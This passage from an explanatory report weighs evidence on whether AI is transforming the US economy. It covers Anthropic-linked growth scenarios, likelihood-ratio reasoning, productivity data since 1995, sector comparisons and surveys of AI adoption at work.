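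| Contradictory | None |

Six positive readings out of 12 are limited evidence of an AI-driven transformation. Six or more would turn up only about 2 percent of the time if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, but several of the indicators overlap, and a series can earn a strong rating just by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both of its strong readings as continuations of historical trends and sees no decisive evidence of transformation. All three of its growth and productivity measures remain in the neutral range.

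Ratings near a boundary can also change when little has happened. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates "neutral" in an earlier version of the tracker and now rates them "mild", but its written description has not changed.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 give values that a statistic should reach by a given year, which neither set of tests does. Their model uses the formula behind Acemoglu's estimate to calculate the gain in TFP, then calculates the effects on investment, incomes and jobs. It assumes GDP would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

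| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Part of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 tasks automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

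The first three assumptions determine the gain in TFP, and the last two mostly determine who receives it. An accountant who works faster with AI's help still receives the pay for that work, but when AI does the work alone, the pay goes to whoever owns the machines, even if the cost saving is small. Accountants who lose their jobs must then look for work in less exposed occupations, such as nursing or construction. This switch is hardest in the model's extreme scenario.

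| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| TFP growth | 1.0 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Labor share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Average pay, compared with no AI | | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
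| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |

*These values are for the start of 2030, so the growth rates describe 2029.*

The extreme scenario combines fast growth with high unemployment, like the economy Amodei described at Davos. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to knowledge workers would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

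Some of these results depend much more on the model's assumptions than others do. GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21 to 43 percent above its path without AI, depending on how easily the economy can add capital. Average pay ranges from 9 percent below its own path without AI to 30 percent above it. Unemployment ranges from 3.1 to 15.2 percent, depending heavily on how fast knowledge workers' wages adjust. A stable unemployment rate would therefore not rule out the extreme scenario, because their wages might have fallen instead.

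Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper, has a commercial interest in what people expect from AI. Several of the paper's inputs come from data on how people use Anthropic's models. The authors present the views as their own, call the scenarios illustrative, and attach no probabilities to them.

Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents an interactive version of the model, some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would decline at all, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

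Reviewers also wanted a clearer statement that the model leaves out the extra demand created by data center construction. The omission matters because a building boom could push GDP growth toward the substantial scenario's figure for a year or two, even if AI were doing no more work than in the modest scenario.

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from about 3 to 10 percent, and about a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

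The survey is weak evidence about the economy's future because respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered all five questions. It is more useful as a record of how far the public disagrees. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### How long productivity figures would take to decide

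Korinek and colleagues report that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Even then, normal variation in the statistics could hide it. Suppose that yearly TFP growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This is an assumption, not an official figure. If growth in some year exactly matches one scenario, the likelihood ratio in favor of that scenario over another is:

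likelihood ratio = e^(d² ÷ (2 × 1.2²))

Here d is the difference between the two scenarios' growth rates, in percentage points. For the substantial and modest scenarios in 2029, d is 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1, so the ratio is e^0.42, or about 1.5. One year of 2.3 percent growth would therefore be only weak evidence for the substantial scenario. Starting from even odds, it would take about seven such years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

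The extreme scenario is much easier to tell from the modest one. With 7.3 percent growth, d is 6.1 and the ratio is about 400,000. That ratio is overstated, because recoveries from recessions and data errors produce unusual years more often than the formula assumes. But even if they raised the chance of growth above 6 percent in a given year to 1 percent under the modest scenario, such a year would still favor the extreme scenario by about 86 to 1, which is enough to convince most readers.

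The scenarios' inputs also give approximate figures for earlier years:

| Year | TFP figure due, if the usual schedule holds | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Odds so far, substantial to modest | Odds so far, extreme to modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | March 2028 | 1.1 percent | 1.4 percent | 2.7 percent | 1.03 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2028 | March 2029 | 1.1 percent | 1.8 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.2 to 1 | About 370 to 1 |
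| 2029 | March 2030 | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent | 1.9 to 1 | Over a million to 1 |

*Calculated from the model's published formulas and inputs. The odds start even and assume that growth matches the first scenario named in the column heading.*

If the extreme scenario came true, TFP figures would probably show it by early 2029. If the substantial scenario came true, the figures through 2029 would favor it over the modest one by less than 2 to 1, even though GDP would already be 8 percent higher than without AI.

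These results depend on the assumed standard deviation. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the substantial and modest scenarios would take about three years like 2029 at 0.8 points and about eleven at 1.5 points.

Uncertainty about what growth would have been without AI is a harder problem, because more data do not remove it. The model assumes TFP growth of 1.0 percent without AI, but TFP growth in the US business sector has averaged 1.2 percent since 1950, the same rate as in the modest scenario with AI. If a reader's estimate of growth without AI has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, seven years at 2.3 percent would give odds of only about 4 to 1, and more years at that rate would never raise the odds above about 11 to 1.

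These two scenarios differ by 3 points in GDP growth, rather than 1.1, because AI also attracts investment. If yearly GDP growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, one year at 5.4 percent favors the substantial scenario by about 3 to 1. But GDP is also the measure on which the effects of a data center boom would look most like those of useful AI.

### Signs that should come earlier

In their July 2026 note for the Federal Reserve, Soto and colleagues expect signs to appear first in capability and cost, then in investment and use, and then in productivity and jobs. They base this order on the history of general-purpose technologies.

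The first group of indicators includes the length of tasks that AI can complete and the prices of chips and memory. The second includes technology companies' capital spending, data center construction and a Census Bureau survey of AI use by firms. The third covers productivity in industries with high and low exposure to AI, unemployment among young workers, and layoffs and job openings in the information sector.

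Soto and colleagues judged in July that the US was in a buildout phase. They would see a possible shift to broader change in any of three developments:

- a lasting change in hiring, layoffs or unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI
- productivity gains that accompany the capital spending
- a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure

The gap in productivity growth between industries more and less exposed to AI is especially useful because recessions and GDP revisions affect both groups to some extent, so comparing them removes some of that noise. The comparison is imperfect because exposed industries such as software may have had faster productivity growth even without AI.

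The amount of work that people do with AI should separate the scenarios sooner than productivity does. The model's inputs imply these shares of all work in the economy:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| January 2027 | 1.6 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.6 percent |
| January 2028 | 2.2 percent | 3.9 percent | 7.5 percent |
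| January 2029 | 3.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 17 percent |
| January 2030 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

If researchers could estimate this share with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, an estimate of 7.1 percent in January 2029 would favor the substantial scenario over the modest one by about 10 to 1. TFP figures for 2027 and 2028 would favor it by only 1.2 to 1.

No official survey measures this share directly. Korinek and colleagues based the starting value on data on Claude and a judgment about how often firms that have adopted AI use it. Estimates of use also need accompanying estimates of the cost saving, preferably from firms' actual costs.

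### What the three views imply for the same statistics

The modest scenario fits the modest-gains view well, since it adds only 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth by 2029. The extreme scenario is a version of the fast-transformation view with dates attached, and it is the only one of the three that reaches the double-digit growth OpenAI expects.

Someone who holds the delayed-gains view expects firms to need a decade of reorganization, and so would predict results close to the modest scenario through 2030 and closer to the substantial one later. No scenario matches this view. The substantial scenario adds about as much to TFP growth as past booms added to productivity growth, but does so within about three years.

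| Measurement, roughly in the order it should move | Modest-gains view | Delayed-gains view | Fast-transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability and cost | Rapid improvement possible | Rapid improvement | Improvement that keeps speeding up |
| Investment | Falls back when returns disappoint | Stays high, with more spending on retraining and reorganization | Keeps rising |
| Work done with AI, January 2029 | About 3 percent | Perhaps 3 to 7 percent | About 17 percent |
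| TFP growth in 2029 | About 1.2 percent | About 1 percent, or less if hidden investment is growing | About 7 percent |
| Unemployment, start of 2030 | About 4 percent | About 4 percent | Up to about 12 percent, or lower if knowledge workers' wages fall instead |
| Productivity growth in the 2030s | Little changed | 1 to 1.5 points faster for a decade or two | Far above the historical range |

*The numbers for the modest-gains and fast-transformation views follow the modest and extreme scenarios. The entries for the delayed-gains view are rough estimates.*

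The modest-gains and delayed-gains views predict nearly the same TFP growth through 2029, so official productivity figures cannot distinguish them by then, but evidence of reorganization inside firms might.

The first serious productivity test of the fast-transformation view comes in March 2029. If TFP grew only about 1.1 percent in both 2027 and 2028, the figures would favor the modest scenario over the extreme one by about 370 to 1. That would be very strong evidence against a transformation by 2030, but not against one in the late 2030s. People who expect growth to take off only after rapid progress in robotics, which the model leaves out, could accept the result without changing their minds.

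## What the productivity figures show

US labor productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. This increase of about 0.7 percentage points is larger than AI would produce under the modest-gains view, but tiny compared with the increases expected later under the fast-transformation view. Economists disagree about how much of the pickup comes from AI and whether it will last.

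### The record since 1995

Productivity grew quickly during the computer boom and slowly afterward. In the table, the labor productivity rates for the first two periods come from Syverson's summary for the Economic Innovation Group, and the total factor productivity (TFP) rates for the same periods come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The yearly figures come from the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

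| Period | Labor productivity growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computer boom | Nearly 3.0 percent a year (1995–2004) | 1.7 percent a year (1997–2005) |
| Before the pandemic | About 1.5 percent a year (2010s) | 0.4 percent a year (2005–2018) |
| 2021 | 2.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 2022 | −1.6 percent | −1.1 percent |
| 2023 | 2.3 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 2024 | 3.0 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 2025 | 2.2 percent | 0.8 percent |

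Productivity figures from the pandemic years are a poor guide to technology's effects. Layoffs in 2020 fell heavily on restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low. Average output per hour among people still working therefore jumped by 5.5 percent, according to FRED, and fell back as the laid-off workers returned. Syverson thinks most of this swing was a measurement effect.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth averaged 1.3 percent from 2023 through 2025, about three times its pace in 2005–2018. Including 2022, when TFP fell, lowers the average to 0.7 percent. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI use was rising fast. An AI-driven productivity boom should make growth speed up as use rises, but two years are too few to rule one out.

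### The third quarter of 2026

On November 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that labor productivity had grown at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8 percent, 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reported. Growth over the four quarters was an unremarkable 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

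A single quarterly reading like 3.6 percent is weak evidence because the growth rate varies so much from quarter to quarter. Growth in the second quarter was 2.1 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St., so the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points in three months, about twice the total increase since the 2010s. A year earlier, productivity grew at an annualized 4.9 percent in the third quarter but only 1.9 percent over four quarters, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research organization.

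If quarterly rates vary around their trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reading of 3.6 percent is only about 1.3 times as likely with a trend of 2.5 percent as with a trend of 1.5 percent.

Even averages over several years depend on the starting date. The first two rows below come from Fleming's *Q1 2026* (2026), a review of the US data for The Productivity Institute. The last comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) and covers the slightly broader business sector.

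| Start | End | Labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | First quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |
| First quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4 percent |
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 | About 2.2 percent |
| First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 percent |

The period in the second row starts when the pandemic had pushed productivity up, and the periods in the last two rows start after it had fallen back. The first row gives the fairest comparison because its period starts before the swing, and it still shows productivity growing about 0.6 points faster than in the 2010s.

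### Timing

The pickup in productivity growth began too early for generative AI to have started it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Syverson notes that AI investment was still small at the time of the pickup. He points instead to the surge in job changes and new businesses as the economy emerged from the pandemic. Fleming reports survey figures implying that fewer than 4 percent of US firms used AI to produce goods or services in October 2023.

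The mid-2026 estimate by Korinek and colleagues suggests that AI has not since replaced the earlier causes as the main source of the pickup. It puts the total TFP gain from AI at 0.25 to 0.38 percent, or about 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points a year, which is between a seventh and a fifth of the pickup.

Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve, has another answer to the timing problem. He told geekway that the AI effects now in the statistics probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too recent to have had a visible effect. This is plausible, but it would mean that today's productivity figures are no evidence for or against generative AI, the technology on which the companies base their abundance claims.

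Executives also talk mostly about AI's future gains. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that in companies' quarterly calls with investors, about 95 percent of the sentences on productivity that mention AI refer to gains still to come.

### Sectors that use more AI

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this by calculating each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is the sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked. If growth rises by 2 percentage points in a sector with a tenth of all hours, that adds 0.2 points to the national rate. He compared the change in each sector's contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, counting larger firms more heavily.

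Productivity growth sped up more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main reason is retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little AI use. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance.

Syverson rightly warns against relying on that second result. Removing the sector that fits worst will strengthen almost any correlation. Excluding retail would be justified only if something unrelated to AI clearly explained its gains, and then other sectors would need the same scrutiny. His later period also includes about three years before ChatGPT.

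Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI:

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health |
| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but Soto and colleagues found that the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, also found that sectors that use a lot of AI have faster productivity growth but already had it before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

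The least supportive result comes from Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In an analysis for CSIS, he tested six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up through 2024.

Luck's data rule out AI effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024, but they end before the recent rise in AI use. On November 20, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025, so researchers can now extend such comparisons by a year. If a link between AI use and faster growth appeared in 2025 after being absent through 2024, it would be better evidence of AI's effect than any national figure published so far.

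The pickup is also narrow. It overlapped with a decline in manufacturing, where total factor productivity fell in 70 of 86 detailed industries in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fleming puts manufacturing productivity in early 2026 at 3 percent below its 2011 peak. In the 1920s, by contrast, electrification came with faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. Manufacturing is only about a tenth of the US economy, so national productivity growth can rise without it, but a general-purpose technology should eventually reach factories.

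### Software's contribution

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that AI is already materially affecting official productivity measures. It estimates that software and software research accounted for half of US labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. Growth averaged 2 percent a year in that period, 1.2 percentage points more than in 2012–2017, and software accounted for half of that increase too.

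*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) separates firms that produce software from firms that use it. AI can help producers write better software with the same staff, which raises their TFP. It can also lead other firms to buy more software, which raises their output per hour through capital deepening. The paper reports that software producers make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP.

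This is good evidence that software matters but weaker evidence about AI, because most software is not AI and the official data cannot separate the two. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that businesses use. A new payroll system and an AI agent can therefore both count as software capital. The acceleration also starts in 2017, and it looks large partly because growth in the preceding period was unusually slow, at about 0.8 percent a year.

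Luck's result and this one can both be true. He tested whether industries more exposed to AI did better across the whole economy, and such a test could miss large gains in a few software industries. Together, the two results suggest that the producers of digital technology have gained a lot and most of its users have gained little so far. That pattern fits the early part of the delayed-gains view. It would also fit the modest-gains view if the gains never spread.

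### Brynjolfsson's takeoff and the CSIS reply

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity takeoff had become visible. As Ma reported his reasoning, the government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 3.7 percent. An economy that grows that fast with hardly any new workers must be producing more per worker. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and that the US was moving from investing in AI to seeing the results. He said confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

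The official figures were weaker than he expected. By late March, the government estimated that productivity had grown 2.1 percent in 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and nonfarm business output had grown at only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is above the 2010s average but slower than in 2023 or 2024, so 2025 does not look like the year of a takeoff.

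The job figures may also be misleading. Fleming points out that employers usually count unauthorized immigrants in the monthly survey but leave them out of the unemployment insurance reports that the government later uses to correct it. The correction could therefore remove people who were working and make productivity look too high. The effect is probably small, because even if the entire cut of about 400,000 jobs were an error of this kind, it would change productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

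Luck argues that the pickup is mostly an adjustment in the labor market. By his figures, labor productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Output grew at about the same pace as before, but annual growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration in TFP.

He contrasts this with the internet boom of 1995–2000, when output growth rose to about 5 percent a year from the usual 3 percent. He thinks today's pattern looks more like the recovery after the 2009 recession, when firms raised output per hour mainly by employing fewer people. He also doesn't think the present resembles the years just before the internet boom, because hours were rising then and he describes them as falling now. That description is slightly too strong, because output grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and labor productivity 2.2 percent,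 so hours rose by about 0.4 percent, although they dipped around the end of the year.

Slow growth in hours could also be a result of AI, since labor-saving technology lets firms produce more without hiring. Luck accepts this but points out that capital input has grown more slowly too, which is odd if firms are replacing workers with machines. His main evidence is that growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2020 and 2021. The size of this surplus predicted the slowdown even after he controlled for exposure to AI, while none of the AI measures predicted it.

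This is better evidence than the national totals, but firms keeping surplus workers during the pandemic and later letting them go cannot explain all of the rise in productivity. That alone should have made productivity dip and then return to its old path. Instead, by early 2026 productivity was almost 4 percent above the level it would have reached by growing 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2019. Something else must have raised it, or firms must now be running with unusually few workers.

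Measurement error could also explain part of the statistical relationship. If the data overstated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have kept too many workers and then shed them.

The dispute already matters for government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast for the first time. Luck calculates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher if the part of the acceleration he attributes to labor disappeared.

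### Heavier use of existing equipment

Another explanation, from Tedeschi, is that firms are getting more out of buildings and machines they already own. A hotel that fills more of its rooms without adding staff produces more per hour of work, even though its technology has not changed. The same is true of a factory that runs longer shifts or a data center that leaves fewer of its chips idle.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimate how much of TFP growth comes from such changes in utilization, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. What remains is a better measure of technology:

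utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data, as updated on August 10, 2026, give these growth rates for the business sector:

| Quarter | Labor productivity | TFP | Utilization | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.6 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.3 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.3 percent |
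| First quarter of 2026 | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 2.3 percent | −2.1 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.2 percent | −0.3 percent | 1.9 percent | −2.2 percent |
| Average | 2.0 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.5 percent | −0.4 percent |

If the figures are taken literally, heavier use of workers and equipment explains more than all of the year's TFP growth. This weakens the case for seeing an AI takeoff in the headline figures. It is consistent with either a small effect of AI or a larger one that the statistics do not yet record because of the J-curve.

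The quarterly estimates are too erratic to take literally. The readings for early 2026 imply that technology was getting worse by 2 percent a year, which rarely happens, so they probably contain large errors. The adjustment for utilization might also remove some of AI's real contribution. If demand for AI fills idle servers, the extra output counts as higher utilization.

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published by the San Francisco Fed in May 2026, found that labor productivity had risen since 2022 without a matching rise in adjusted TFP. It did not find strong evidence of a new era of fast growth. It also noted that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s boom, and gave this as a reason for cautious optimism.

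If either Luck or Tedeschi has identified the main cause of the recent productivity gains, growth should slow toward its old rate by about 2028, because firms can shed surplus workers only once and a full hotel cannot fill more rooms. If growth stays above 2 percent while utilization levels off and hiring recovers, both explanations will look much weaker and AI will look like a more important cause.

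### Britain and Europe

Britain might seem to offer independent evidence of a pickup. Output per hour there was 2.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Office for National Statistics, so it grew slightly faster than in the United States. But the agency had just changed how it measures labor, and the choice of method can decide whether Britain has had a pickup at all. The Resolution Foundation (2026), a British think tank, compared two estimates that use the same output figures but different counts of workers:

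| Source for the number of workers | Productivity growth per year, two years to mid-2024 | Two years to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey | −0.1 percent | −0.2 percent |
| Mainly administrative records | −0.7 percent | 1.1 percent |

The think tank prefers the second estimate because the household survey has had problems since the pandemic. Even if that estimate is right, AI need not be the cause. The Resolution Foundation calculates that output per hour was still about 5 percent below the path official forecasters expected before the pandemic, so Britain may simply be recovering from a series of shocks that included Brexit and high energy prices.

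Continental Europe could provide a better test, because its firms have invested less in software and related assets. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI will eventually add as much as 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. If these investments are driving the pickup in US productivity growth, the gap between the United States and Europe should widen, and growth should pick up first in the European countries that invest most.

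### The Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet

To settle a similar argument, Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. The bet covers 40 quarters, according to the terms reproduced on Metaculus, and 27 of those quarters now have data.

Growth averaged 2.1 percent over the first 25 of those quarters, by Fleming's figures. The next two came in at annualized rates of 2.1 and 3.6 percent:

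average so far = (25 × 2.1 + 2.1 + 3.6) ÷ 27 = about 2.2 percent

average needed from now on = (40 × 1.8 − 58.2) ÷ 13 = about 1.1 percent

*The figure 58.2 is the sum in the first line. The calculation uses the closely related series for the whole nonfarm business sector and ignores later revisions to the first 25 quarters.*

Brynjolfsson is clearly ahead. He would win even if the pickup ended tomorrow and growth returned to about 1.5 percent.

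The result will therefore reveal little about AI. Suppose that growth over the remaining 13 quarters averages about 1.7 percent under the modest-gains view and 1.5 percent under the delayed-gains view, where the benefits come after 2029. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points around those averages, the chances are roughly:

| Result | Modest-gains view | Delayed-gains view | Fast-transformation view, with a takeoff before 2030 |
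|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson wins | 80 percent | 70 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| Gordon wins | 20 percent | 30 percent | Almost none |

A win for Brynjolfsson would favor a takeoff before 2030 over modest gains by only about 1.25 to 1. A win for Gordon would be strong evidence against such a takeoff, but it would favor delayed gains over modest ones by just 1.5 to 1. Brynjolfsson is most likely to lose under the delayed-gains view, which is the closest to his own.

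## How widely and deeply AI is used at work

Surveys of AI use should help distinguish between the rival views sooner than productivity figures can. By late 2026, 25 percent of US businesses used AI and 53 percent of employees used it at least a few times a year, but only about 6 percent of working hours involved generative AI. These figures are compatible because they count businesses, people and hours respectively. A fast transformation depends most on how much work AI completes without a person, which nobody measures well.

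### Firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million US businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the bureau received about 20,000 replies to each biweekly round in late 2025. Respondents say whether their business used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest reading at 25.0 percent and reports that 28.2 percent expect to use AI within six months.

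The trend is hard to follow because the bureau has changed the question twice. It first asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that this use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. The 25 percent figure probably comes from this newest wording, which may have changed some answers.

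Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. The share is now 2.3 percentage points above what businesses predicted six months ago. The 28.2 percent figure is therefore a reasonable forecast for mid-2027, though it may be low.

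A business that answers yes in this survey may use AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57 percent of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

### Workers and their hours

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks employees' use of AI through web surveys of a randomly recruited panel. The February 2026 round had 23,717 respondents, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. By August, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 32 percent at least a few times a week. Sixteen percent used it every day, up from 13 percent in February.

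The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure hours of AI use as well as the number of users. In their Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, they ask workers how many days they used generative AI and for how long, then compare the answers with total hours worked. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 6.3 percent of all working hours involved it. The share of hours was 4.1 percent in late 2024.

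Generative AI is used in most occupations, but few tasks are ones for which most workers use it. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). For more than 97 percent of job tasks, half or fewer of the people who do the task use AI for it. About 61 percent of people who read documents for technical information use AI for that task, while nobody reported using it to drive a truck.

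Some gaps between predicted and actual use support the argument that institutions slow adoption. Ratings of medical secretaries' tasks predicted that 61 percent would use AI, but only 17 percent do. The St. Louis Fed links such gaps to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. In its survey, people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so hours of use could keep rising after the number of users levels off.

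### Work that AI completes alone

In the Census Bureau's supplement from late 2025 and early 2026, 66 percent of businesses with AI used it only to help workers with their tasks. So at most 34 percent of them, or about 6 percent of all businesses, used it to replace workers on any task, and how much work this involved is unknown.

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude to measure how people delegate work. In the September 2025 edition, users delegated the whole task in about half of conversations in the Claude app. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, the share was 77 percent. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so both shares may be out of date.

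These percentages describe only Claude's users, and they count conversations, not hours. A delegated task may also take an hour to check. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) add in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that researchers usually classify chats without knowing the user's occupation, and tend to assign too many of them to generic activities.

### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use at work from the same few months of late 2025 ranged from 18 percent to 78 percent, with the highest coming from the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives. The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026).

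| Survey, late 2025 | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18 percent | Businesses that use AI |
| Federal Reserve household survey | 25 percent | Workers who use generative AI on the job |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32 percent | Employees of businesses that use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41 percent | Workers who use generative AI on the job |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 41 percent | Employees of businesses where workers use AI for their tasks |
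| Atlanta Fed | 78 percent | Employees of businesses that use AI |

Allen thinks survey estimates of AI use differ mainly because some surveys count businesses and others count people. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employees account for more than half of the workforce and use AI the most. Weighting firms by employment therefore raises the estimate.

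Weighting by employment explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. It raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. The rest of the gap must come from question wording, who answers, or real differences between the samples. Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. Census Bureau respondents may also count only substantial use, because the original question was about production.

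The worker surveys are also hard to reconcile. The Census Bureau's data imply that 41 percent of employees work at businesses where anyone uses AI for work tasks. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41 percent of all workers use generative AI. For both to be right, nearly everyone at those businesses would have to use it. Either businesses are unaware of much of their employees' AI use, or people who answer online surveys use AI more than average. The lower figure from the Federal Reserve's household survey somewhat supports the second explanation.

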